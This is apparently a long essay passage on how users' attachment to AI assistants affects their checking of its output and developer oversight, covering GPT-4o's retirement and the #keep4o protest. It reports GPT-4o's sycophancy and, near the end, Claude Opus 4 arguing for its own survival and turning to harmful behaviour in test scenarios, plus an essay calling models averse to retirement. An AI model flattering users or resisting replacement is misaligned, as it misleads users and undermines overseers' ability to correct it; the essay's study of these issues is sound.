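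The file mainly lists benefits in response to the charge of harm. In a survey of 645 people, 65 per cent of users with disabilities called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid, and 90 per cent of autistic users said it worked as a "cognitive bridge". To these people, being told that their reliance on the model is unhealthy may sound like being told the same about a hearing aid. Every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it failed to meet their accessibility needs, which suggests that the survey reached few people who were content with the newer models. Even if most users benefited, that wouldn't show that the model was safe for the rest.

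Almost none of this suggests that people felt a fault in GPT-4o as a fault in themselves. The closest statement is from a user quoted by Gizmodo, who wrote of a companion called Marko, "He came from me. He mirrored me". But she was consoling herself over losing him, not answering a critic, and she was repeating what Marko had told her the night before.

### Were they defending the model or themselves?

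A simpler explanation for much of the anger is that users objected to being called ill. A person can resent a company that calls her deluded without regarding GPT-4o as part of herself. In the Adidas experiment, by contrast, the bad news wasn't about the customers. As long as critics of GPT-4o criticise the model and its users together, we can't tell which criticism provoked the response.

Users may also reject a criticism because it is wrong. OpenAI had already rolled back the most flattering version of GPT-4o, so a user had a point if she objected in August 2025 that critics were describing a version that no longer existed. But she would have been wrong, and perhaps defensive, to conclude that the flattery had gone, because OpenAI still designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

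Some criticisms of a model leave its users no way to disagree. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to emotion can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. That is a reasonable worry about how companies design models. But if a critic uses it to answer a particular user, anything she says in the model's favour counts as more evidence that the model has influenced her. To be fair to her, the critic has to say what evidence would count in the model's favour, and then consider the evidence she gives.

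Researchers could adapt the brand experiments to separate these motives. They could first measure users' self-extension and attachment, then show them a true and specific fault in their assistant without commenting on the people who use it. Some users would write about an unrelated value before seeing the fault, and others would read about the same fault in a rival assistant.

| Why the user rejects the criticism | Her self-esteem | After affirming an unrelated value | The same fault in a rival assistant |
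|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is part of her | Falls | She admits the fault more readily | She accepts it easily |
| She is loyal to it as a friend | Changes little, though she may be angry on its behalf | She still defends it | She accepts it easily |
| She thinks the evidence is weak | Changes little | She still thinks the evidence is weak | She doubts it there too |

Real users won't fit the rows this neatly. A user may know her own assistant well and the rival only by reputation, which is a legitimate reason to treat them differently. The affirmation column is therefore the most useful for identifying self-extension, even though the finding behind it is the one that Jhih-Syuan Lin failed to reproduce.

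### Criticism that users might accept

If users mainly resent what critics imply about them, critics can easily avoid this by describing the model's fault without mentioning its users. A critic who says "GPT-4o often agrees with plans that it should question" makes the same point about the model as Altman did with his remark about a "yes man", but doesn't tell users what they wanted.

A specific criticism also gives the user something to check. The grant writer can do little with the claim that AI is unreliable except agree or take offence, but if she reads that Claude tends to give last year's deadlines for a certain kind of grant, she can look up three of them in five minutes. The car owners who read about the faulty heating, which might affect them, were more inclined to take the problem up with the company than those who read about the factories (4.09 against 3.37 out of 7). In an earlier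 study of computer owners by the same researcher, people who felt more at one with the brand were also more inclined to raise problems with the company. A user who regards an assistant as part of herself might therefore keep reporting its faults, provided the criticism doesn't stop her wanting them fixed.

Self-affirmation is harder to use outside a laboratory, because few people will write about their religion before reading a warning about software. A critic could instead present spotting the model's errors as something the user is good at, for example by telling an experienced grant writer that she will notice an outdated deadline faster than anyone else. This might protect her self-esteem in a similar way, but nobody has tested it with AI assistants. It could also flatter her into thinking that she will catch every mistake.

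The timing and source of criticism probably matter as well. In the campaign's survey, 81 per cent of users who relied on GPT-4o for accessibility said that its guardrails, the built-in safety measures that can interrupt or redirect a conversation, had made them feel shamed or disempowered. Only 3 per cent said the guardrails had led them to reach out to other people, which was the intended effect. The survey's respondents were not typical users, but a person in distress is in a poor position to weigh a warning about relying on the thing she has turned to for help. OpenAI also criticised reliance on GPT-4o while taking the model away, so users could easily suspect that it was making excuses. They might have listened more patiently to the same criticism from an outside researcher with no replacement product to offer.

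## Do users check output that feels like their own?

A critic can tell users that a model has a fault, but most mistakes in an assistant's answers come with no warning. If the grant writer doesn't spot a wrong figure in Claude's draft, the error goes to the funder.

A user who regards Claude as part of how she thinks may miss more of its mistakes, because people can take outside words and ideas as their own, and they judge their own reasoning leniently. In experiments, people who use AI do accept many wrong answers. There is some evidence for each part of this argument, but no study discussed here tests the parts together, and people may accept wrong answers for a different reason.

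### Feeling that one has spoken

A virtual reality experiment that Domna Banakou and Mel Slater published in 2014 provides evidence that people can claim words they didn't produce. Participants saw a virtual body where their own should have been, and it copied their movements. When the body spoke, they felt that they were speaking, although they had said nothing. When they read words aloud afterwards, the pitch of their voices had risen by about 15 hertz, towards the virtual body's higher voice. Both effects disappeared if the body moved out of time with them.

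*Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking* (Banakou and Slater, 2017) tested whether this also happens when people don't control the body's limbs. Thirty-six people sat still and watched a virtual ball bounce on the hands and abdomen of their virtual body. Small vibrators touched them in the same places, in time with the ball for half of the participants and at random for the rest. The virtual body then spoke nine Spanish words, such as *casa* and *mesa*, for about five minutes while participants watched its lips move in a virtual mirror.

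Both groups tended to feel that the body was theirs and that they were saying the words. They agreed less that the voice was their own, so people can apparently feel they are speaking in a voice they don't quite recognise. This time, their real voices did not change afterwards. The researchers concluded that the change in 2014 had depended on real control over the body's movements.

The 2017 experiment is limited as evidence about ownership because it had no comparison group without the feeling that the body was their own. The researchers expected mistimed touches to weaken that feeling, but the touches did not have that effect. The 2014 experiment did have a group without the feeling, but its members had also lost control of the body, so the effects of ownership and control are hard to separate.

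An AI assistant doesn't give its user a new body to look down at, and the words in these experiments contained no claims that anyone could check. The results make it more plausible that people can be wrong about whether they produced something, but we need studies of writing to learn whether this happens with written work.

### Who had the idea?

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, studied source memory, or remembering where an idea or text came from. They gave 184 people in the United States and Britain eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants came up with five ideas for each problem, in a few keywords, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and had to use a chatbot for the rest.

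About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, then answered the same question about the wording. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
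|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant alone | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The source of mixed work was the hardest to remember. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had put it into words, participants correctly remembered whose idea it was 37.7 per cent of the time, less often than if they had tossed a coin. For ideas they had and worded alone, they were right 92.4 per cent of the time. The researchers compare the odds of a correct answer, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. These were 95 per cent lower for the chatbot's ideas in the participant's words, at about 0.6 to 1 instead of 12 to 1.

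People also made the opposite mistake, crediting the chatbot about a third of the time with ideas that were their own but that the chatbot had worded. They seem to have inferred each idea's source from the wording, which was all the researchers showed them. More than half mentioned clues such as tone, grammar or length. This strategy is sensible, but it fails whenever one party has the idea and the other writes the sentence.

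A statistical model that separates remembering from guessing supports this reading. It estimates that participants remembered the source of only 39 per cent of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62 per cent of the sentences. When they had to guess, they chose themselves 57 per cent of the time for ideas and the AI 60 per cent of the time for sentences, so they did not have a general habit of claiming the chatbot's work.

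They were also too sure of themselves. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for chatbot ideas they had put in their own words, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

The grant writer produces this kind of mixed work when she rewrites one of Claude's suggestions. Rereading the application a week later, she may assume she thought a claim through when she had only rephrased it. Zindulka and colleagues warn that this mistake could lead people to trust a document too much, but they did not test whether participants checked the misremembered sentences less. They also told participants when to use the chatbot and made them paste its words. Someone who decides for herself when to ask for help might remember it better.

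What users remember a week later also differs from what they feel at the time. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People felt little ownership when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They kept a sense of ownership when they had led the work, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten what it produced. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so it is more useful for ideas than for reliable figures.

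If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for the simple argument. Output would feel most like a user's own when she had argued with it and rewritten it, probably catching some mistakes along the way, and least like her own when she had accepted it at a glance.

### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People also seem to confuse what they know with what they can look up. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on this. According to PsyPost's *searching the internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge*, participants rated how well they could explain things such as how zippers work, some after confirming the explanation online and others without going online. They then assessed their own knowledge, and those who had searched rated it higher. This happened even when the search had returned no results, according to a University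 of Florida summary. Those people had found nothing to mistake for their own knowledge, so the act of searching may itself make people feel knowledgeable.

Ward (2021) reported eight more experiments, with 1,917 people, in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*. His business school, Texas McCombs, describes several of them in the article *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*. People who answered ten general knowledge questions using Google became more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later test without Google. In another experiment, people answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia, and later said where each answer had come from. Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to credit themselves with answers they had found online.

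Speed seems to be part of the explanation, because a slow search gives people time to notice that they don't know the answer. When Ward made Google take 25 seconds to return results, users no longer overrated what they knew. Hamilton and Qi's *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* likewise found that instant answers raised people's confidence in their own knowledge more than delayed ones did.

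Other researchers have mostly reproduced the basic result. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found in four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. But people who only saw a list of search results before reading were just as confident as the searchers, so a feeling of familiarity may account for much of the effect. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* cites six papers that found this kind of illusion and one, by Ferguson and colleagues, that did not.

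Unlike a search engine, an AI assistant talks, and conversation seems to remind people that the knowledge belongs to somebody or something else. In *Mind or Machine?*, Hamilton, Ward and Yao (2025) compared a search engine with a digital agent that finds information through conversation. The search engine raised people's opinion of their own thinking and memory, but the agent did not. In a second experiment, people who used an agent with human characteristics tended to rate themselves lower than people who had worked alone.

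Findings on language models are more mixed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who received advice from a model became more confident in the model, so they gave it at least some of the credit. But *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), a study of 85 people, found that those who studied with a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. A chat can evidently make people overrate their understanding, even if they know that the chatbot supplied the explanation.

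On this evidence, a user is more likely to think of autocomplete's suggestions as her own than a chatbot's answers. Autocomplete is fast, doesn't address her as another person would, and mixes its words with hers. A chatbot's answers are easier to recognise when they arrive but hard to trace once she has reworded them.

### Do people go easy on their own reasoning?

Suppose the grant writer comes to think of one of Claude's arguments as her own. To predict whether she would then judge it more leniently, it helps to know how people judge the same argument when they believe it is theirs and when they believe it is someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by tricking people into assessing their own arguments.

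In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems, choosing from five possible answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told each participant that she had given a different answer from her real one, and presented her real answer and explanation as the other person's.

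When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53 per cent of participants said they had noticed it, and the main analysis excluded them. Of those who had been fooled, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of their own arguments for wrong answers but only 41 per cent of those for correct answers, so the share with the correct answer rose from 41 to 62 per cent.

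People might have improved only because they were seeing the problem a second time. To control for this, in the second experiment 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer and then wrote an argument for it. Most kept their first answer when writing the argument, and they were no more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a correct one. Later, 46 per cent noticed the swap. Of the others, 58 per cent rejected their own argument, and they again rejected bad arguments more often than good ones (69 against 43 per cent).

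These percentages exclude about half of the participants, so they don't describe people in general. Participants who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the swap and be excluded, so those who remained were worse at the problems than the full group. Some of those excluded may also have been fooled, since only about a third of the people in the first experiment who said they had noticed the swap could identify the altered problem.

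A bigger problem is that the swap changed two things at once. The argument seemed to come from someone else, and it contradicted the answer the participant now believed she had given. Trouche and colleagues think that people examine an argument superficially whenever they agree with its conclusion, whoever made it. If so, the grant writer will check an answer less carefully if it confirms what she already thinks than if it contradicts her, whether or not it feels like hers. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would have to keep the participant's answer the same and change only the argument's stated author.

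### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) is the largest of these studies of how people treat an AI's mistakes. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result.

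The three experiments involved 1,372 people and seven questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people immediately think it costs ten. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a confident explanation.

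In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong.

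The 79.8 per cent figure makes the chatbot's influence look larger than it was. People working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake without help. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent measures the harm better, but it understates the effect on those who consulted the chatbot because it includes people who didn't.

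Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent. Their accuracy would have risen by only about five points if correct and wrong help were equally common. People who got more wrong help were not reliably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect that occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have a reason to be accurate.

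In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. They did worse whether or not they used the chatbot, but they were about as likely to follow its wrong answers (72.3 per cent) as people with unlimited time (74.6 per cent). The time limit did make it harder to recover from a wrong answer. In pooled data from all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong still reached the correct answer 19.7 per cent of the time overall, but only 6.2 per cent under time pressure.

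In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among people who received neither payment nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had not become suspicious of everything. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so we can't tell which helped.

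### Deference or self-extension?

These results don't establish that users check output less when it feels like their own, because participants may have accepted the chatbot's answers in the belief that it knew better than they did. That would be deference, which is in a sense the opposite of self-extension because it depends on seeing the assistant as another mind.

Shaw and Nave suggest both that users treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and that users may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own. They measured only the first, by asking participants how much they trusted AI. People with more trust were considerably more likely to follow wrong answers. Participants had also first used this chatbot only minutes earlier, in a survey, so it would be surprising if they already saw it as part of themselves. Deference therefore better explains the results of these experiments.

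Higher confidence doesn't show that users treat an AI as part of themselves, because a patient can be very sure of a diagnosis that she knows came from her doctor. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers slightly better evidence. It describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. But someone can also become surer of herself after talking to a confident friend, without thinking of the friend as part of herself.

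An experiment could separate the explanations by varying who seems to have written an answer. Researchers would recruit people who have used the same assistant for at least a year and first measure their self-extension. Participants would write short factual answers, some alone and some with the assistant. A week later, they would check a set of similar answers, half of which contain one planted error each. Each answer would carry one of three randomly assigned labels: "you", "your assistant" or "another assistant that is equally accurate on these questions".

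| Why she misses errors | Errors caught under "your assistant" compared with "you" | Compared with "another assistant" | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output feels like her own | About the same | Fewer | Telling her that something else wrote it |
| She thinks the assistant knows better | Fewer | About the same | Evidence that the assistant is weak on this subject |
| She is saving effort | About the same | About the same | Payment for each error she finds |

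The last row is necessary because a user may let errors through just to finish, without any view about the source. In the comparison with another assistant, a user may trust the one she knows more than an unfamiliar one with the same track record. Researchers should measure how much users trust each assistant and see whether any difference in checking remains among those who trust both equally.

The false labels would mislead some participants, as the swap did in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues. Waiting a week should make the labels more believable, because people remember mixed work poorly by then. Researchers should still ask participants whether they noticed the false labels, and report the results both with and without those who did. If each person judges one faulty answer, and people catch 20 per cent of errors under one label and 30 per cent under another, the study would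 need about 290 people per label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### How many errors would get through?

Suppose the grant writer asks Claude 200 questions over a few months, and 20 of the answers contain an error. If she accepted wrong answers at the rate in the first experiment, she would accept about 16 of the 20 (20 × 0.798). At the rate among people who received payment and feedback, she would accept about 12 (20 × 0.577).

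Her real rate could be much lower. The researchers chose questions that mislead most people, and she may know her field well enough to notice at once that a grant amount is wrong. She can also look things up and draw on a year's experience of where Claude tends to fail. Participants were new to the chatbot, and the researchers told those who took part online not to use outside help. Participants who earned nothing extra for correct answers also had little reason to care whether they were right.

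There are also reasons to expect a higher rate. The laboratory chatbot was wrong about half the time, so an attentive participant could soon grow suspicious. In the example only one answer in ten is wrong, and a user who has checked thirty answers and found no errors may reasonably stop checking. A logic puzzle also contains everything a person needs to find the mistake, whereas the user in the example has to search for a reference to find out that it was invented.

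Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, which changes both the number of errors and the chance of noticing each one. If a better model made 4 errors in 200 answers and she missed 90 per cent of them, three or four would get through. Her applications would contain fewer mistakes than before, even though she was checking less well. The rate at which people accept wrong answers is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know how many wrong answers there are and how serious they are, since one false statement about her charity's finances could matter more than fifteen misspelt names.

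We also can't tell from the calculation what self-extension adds. To estimate that, we would need to compare the rates for two groups of users who trust Claude equally and use it equally often, where only one group regards it as part of how they think.

### Remedies that restore checking

The right remedy depends on why the user isn't checking. If she misremembers which text came from AI, the obvious remedy is to label it. Zindulka and colleagues describe tools that already keep such records. HaLLMark stores a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, and IdeationWeb uses colours to distinguish human ideas from AI ideas on a map. To help with work that mixes human and AI contributions, a tool has to record the source of both the ideas and the wording. If it marks only pasted text, the mark will vanish when the user rewrites the sentence, which is when her memory is least reliable.

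Labels would do little about deference. People in Shaw and Nave's experiments knew the answers came from a chatbot, because they had just asked it, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. A label could make matters worse for some users. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites research in which just knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much in risky decisions. A more useful label might show whether anyone has checked the claim. "Suggested by Claude, not yet checked" would show the grant writer that the claim still needs checking, whatever she thinks of Claude.

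Feedback has the best direct evidence. Combined with payment, it doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. But few real tasks provide feedback after every answer. The grant writer could create some by thoroughly checking 20 of her 200 answers, chosen at random. On average she would find two of the 20 errors among the 200, with about an 11 per cent chance of finding none. Two errors are too few to measure Claude's accuracy well, but she would see what its mistakes look like and that she had missed them.

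The work of Trouche and colleagues suggests that presenting the output as someone else's could help. If a user regards Claude's draft as her own, imagining that a new colleague wrote it might lead her to scrutinize it as she would other people's work. This should help a deferential user less, because she already thinks of the draft as someone else's and trusts it for that reason. The imagined author would have to be someone whose work she would normally question. The experiments also don't establish whether changing the author is enough when the user agrees with the conclusion.

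Giving an assistant a more human manner might make it seem more separate from its user, but this could reduce one cause of unchecked errors while increasing another. In research by Hamilton and colleagues, an agent with human characteristics did not make people overrate themselves, and may have made them think less of their own abilities. Users might then be less likely to mistake the assistant's knowledge for their own, but people who feel less able than their assistant have another reason to defer to it.

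Asking people to think before they see the answer avoids this problem. The New Statesman (2022) reports that when Ward had people write down their own answer before they used Google, they judged their performance more accurately. A user who tries first can see what she knew without help, and she may look more closely at the assistant's answer if it differs from hers. Chatbots can include a similar step. Eleftheriou and colleagues designed three alternatives to the standard chatbot, one of which gives guided hints, and people learned least with the standard version. Their study did not measure whether people caught the chatbot's mistakes.

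A first attempt takes time, and people usually use an assistant to save time. The grant writer would soon give up the habit if she had to do this for every request. She could keep it for claims that would do real damage if wrong, such as the budget total or the number of people her charity has helped, and write down her own estimate before asking Claude.

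## What does this do to oversight by developers and the public?

A developer can correct a fault for everyone only if it learns of the fault and can change or withdraw the model. Users can make this harder, for example by campaigning to keep a faulty model, rewarding its faults when they rate its answers, or approving its work without examining it.

### When users delay a withdrawal

GPT-4o is an example of a delayed retirement. Digital Watch's *GPT-4o set for retirement as OpenAI shifts focus to newer systems* describes the model's return to ChatGPT as a temporary reversal prompted by widespread criticism. The reversal lasted 185 days, from 12 August 2025 to 13 February 2026, and during that time paying customers could keep using a model with a known tendency to flatter them.

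The protesters were a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 700 million a week in August 2025, according to Platformer. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection of #keep4o posts would be about one in 110,000 of them. Others complained on Reddit and elsewhere, so the true number was higher. A small group can win such a dispute because the model matters a great deal to its members and little to most other people. Users whom GPT-4o was flattering into bad decisions were unlikely to campaign against it, since many presumably liked it.

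The protest and the delay are well documented, but the harm done by the delay is inferred. Nobody has counted how many people were harmed by using GPT-4o in those six months who would have been safe with GPT-5. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to please subscribers. It reduced some of the risk by switching sensitive conversations to other models, and the campaign did not stop the final withdrawal once OpenAI announced it.

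The loss of a companion or a choice explains this protest better than self-extension does. One of the few remarks that sound like self-extension comes from a funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had begun to retire. About 200 people held the funeral in San Francisco in August 2025. According to Platformer, one speaker said, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet." But a person might say the same of a teacher who influenced who they became, and people hold funerals for others rather than for parts of themselves.

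### When ratings shape the next model

When a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings, the next version may give more of the kinds of answers they liked, including some bad ones. Users who dislike the new version may leave, which would leave the next round of ratings to those who enjoy it.

An invented example shows how little it can take. Suppose a developer scores answers by combining an expert's mark with users' approval, both out of 10:

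score = (1 − w) × expert's mark + w × users' approval

The grant writer asks for an opinion on a weak proposal. Experts would rate a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users would rate them 5 and 9. If w is the weight on users' ratings and the rest goes to the experts', the candid answer scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so they tie when w is one third. If the developer raises w from 0.3 to 0.4, training starts to favour flattery, even though the ratings have not changed.

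Something similar seems to have happened before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

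There is one good example of ratings helping to make a model worse, and the developer reversed the change within days. There may also be a slower process, in which each new model pleases its users a little more and helps them a little less, but that is an inference. Sharma and colleagues' findings about ratings and preference models neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Self-extension may not matter much here either, because flattery can also please someone who regards the assistant as a tool. Self-extension could even help the developer, since a user who relies on Claude to test her ideas might mark an answer down for agreeing too easily, just as she would be annoyed with herself for missing an objection. To find out, a developer would have to ask a sample of users how they regard the assistant and compare their ratings of the same answers.

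### When approval becomes a formality

Many organisations have an AI system recommend a decision and a person approve it. Suppose an official spends six hours a day on benefit claims and decides 12 of them, at 30 minutes each. Her office then gives her an AI system that recommends a decision on every claim. She finds it reliable and works faster, and her manager raises the target to 48 a day. She now has seven and a half minutes for each claim. If it takes 20 minutes to read a file, she can't check the recommendation properly, whether or not she trusts the system.

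Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this problem. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on such output automatically or too much. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

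The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Anyone who has to comply will need to check which date is now in force. The grant writer's ordinary use of Claude is not high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it whichever date is in force.

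Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a human overseer must catch. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features, it generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them accepts 80 per cent of wrong matches, about the rate at which people without payment or feedback accepted wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Both will accept 64 per cent of wrong matches if their mistakes are independent, but closer to 80 per cent if they trust the system for the same reasons and so tend to miss the same errors.

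Trained officials may not accept wrong recommendations as readily as those participants did, because officials know more about their cases and have more to lose. Deference, saving effort and lack of time all seem more likely causes of such acceptance than self-extension. But if an official did come to see the system's recommendations as her own judgement, she might not realise that Article 14's warning applied to her, because she wouldn't think she was relying on anything.

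An employer can't tell from a person's approval rate whether she is checking a system's recommendations. If a system is right 98 per cent of the time, a perfect checker approves 98 per cent of its recommendations, and so does someone who rejects one in fifty at random. The employer could find out more by planting cases with known errors and counting how many she catches, as long as someone removes those cases before they affect a real claimant.

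### Protest as a check on companies

Users who resist a change may also be right about it. A company can retire a good model to save money, or replace it with one that is worse at something the company's tests don't measure. People who work with a model every day may notice a new fault quickly, as users did with GPT-4o's flattery, whereas regulators rarely follow a model that closely.

Some reports from users are inaccurate. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person asked the company to keep a version of GPT-4o for software built around it. Another replied that the request contained false statements typical of text from poor AI models, and that three other versions of GPT-4o were still available. The point about the alternatives was fair, though Wu notes that the latest of them predated the version people had been using in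 ChatGPT.

Some of what protesters won in August 2025 made OpenAI easier to hold to account. Platformer reported that Altman said ChatGPT would start showing which model had answered. Without this, a user who gets a bad answer can't tell which model to report. OpenAI also gave longer notice of some later model withdrawals.

The campaign also kept a record of the company's promises. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the final withdrawal, accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust" and of failing to give the "plenty of notice" it had promised. Outsiders can check the second charge against the 15 days' notice that ChatGPT users got.

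Losing a tool that works is also a harm, even if the tool has faults. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who called GPT-4o "a vital accessibility aid" and another, recovering from a chronic illness, who called it "a lifeline". A regulator may be right to recall a medicine that is dangerous for a few patients, but the recall still hurts the patients the medicine was helping, and somebody should help them find another.

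### The campaign at the United Nations

The #keep4o campaign seems to have taken its case to the United Nations as well. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its organisers had invited written submissions from anyone, and the United Nations reports receiving 1,532. The UN's overview of the process doesn't name the contributors, but according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, the movement's submission is in the Dialogue's database.

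The Dialogue covered transparency, accountability and human oversight, so a complaint about sudden withdrawals was relevant, but the complaint had no visible effect on the outcome. The co-chairs' summary identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's benefits and risks, unequal access, human rights and international cooperation. According to the United Nations' account, none of them dealt with retiring models. The Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, so it couldn't have required OpenAI to do anything.

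The forum post was mainly an attempt to persuade Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that AI policy favours people with institutional backing, technical credentials and connections, and leaves out disabled and older users who feel the effects directly. Someone replied that the official feedback form would reach the responsible team more directly. That was sensible advice, but a company can ignore a form much more easily than a public campaign.

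A protest works as oversight when it makes a company give reasons, admit mistakes or keep its promises, but it weakens oversight when it makes the company keep offering a model with a dangerous fault. The #keep4o campaign did some of both. In Wu's data, demands for explanation or accountability slightly outnumbered demands for access.

### What developers have chosen

Anthropic has made the most detailed promises about old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it doesn't promise to act on them.

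Anthropic gives four reasons for caution about retiring models: some users value a particular model, researchers can still learn from old ones, models might have welfare that matters morally, and some have behaved badly when facing replacement. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival. It preferred ethical means but turned to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to how many it serves. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a pilot page of advice on changing models.

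These promises keep it possible to bring a model back, but they don't oblige Anthropic to keep it in service. The petition *Save GPT-4o* cited them as a precedent for OpenAI and said Anthropic had recognised that users form "morally relevant bonds" with models. Anthropic had written only that some users find specific models especially useful or compelling, and it raised moral relevance in connection with the models' own possible experiences.

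The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life. The constitution also accepts that people can reasonably trust sources they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and they would trust it less given evidence that it wasn't. By that standard, the grant writer doesn't need to check every answer, but she should trust Claude less after catching it inventing sources.

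*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Human agency is one of its five values, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat a user's instructions as the clearest sign of what she wants. This is difficult to apply when she tells the assistant to take over decisions that she would be better off making herself. Both documents state the companies' aims but are not evidence of how their models behave after a year of daily use.

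### Does withdrawing models damage alignment?

Some researchers think that withdrawals themselves make AI harder to correct. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement. Starlight thinks that disregarding this aversion harms the alignment of future models, meaning how well their aims and behaviour match what people want from them, and also disrespects existing models. The essay is unfinished, and the founders of Anima Labs, the research group it was written for, had not reviewed it.

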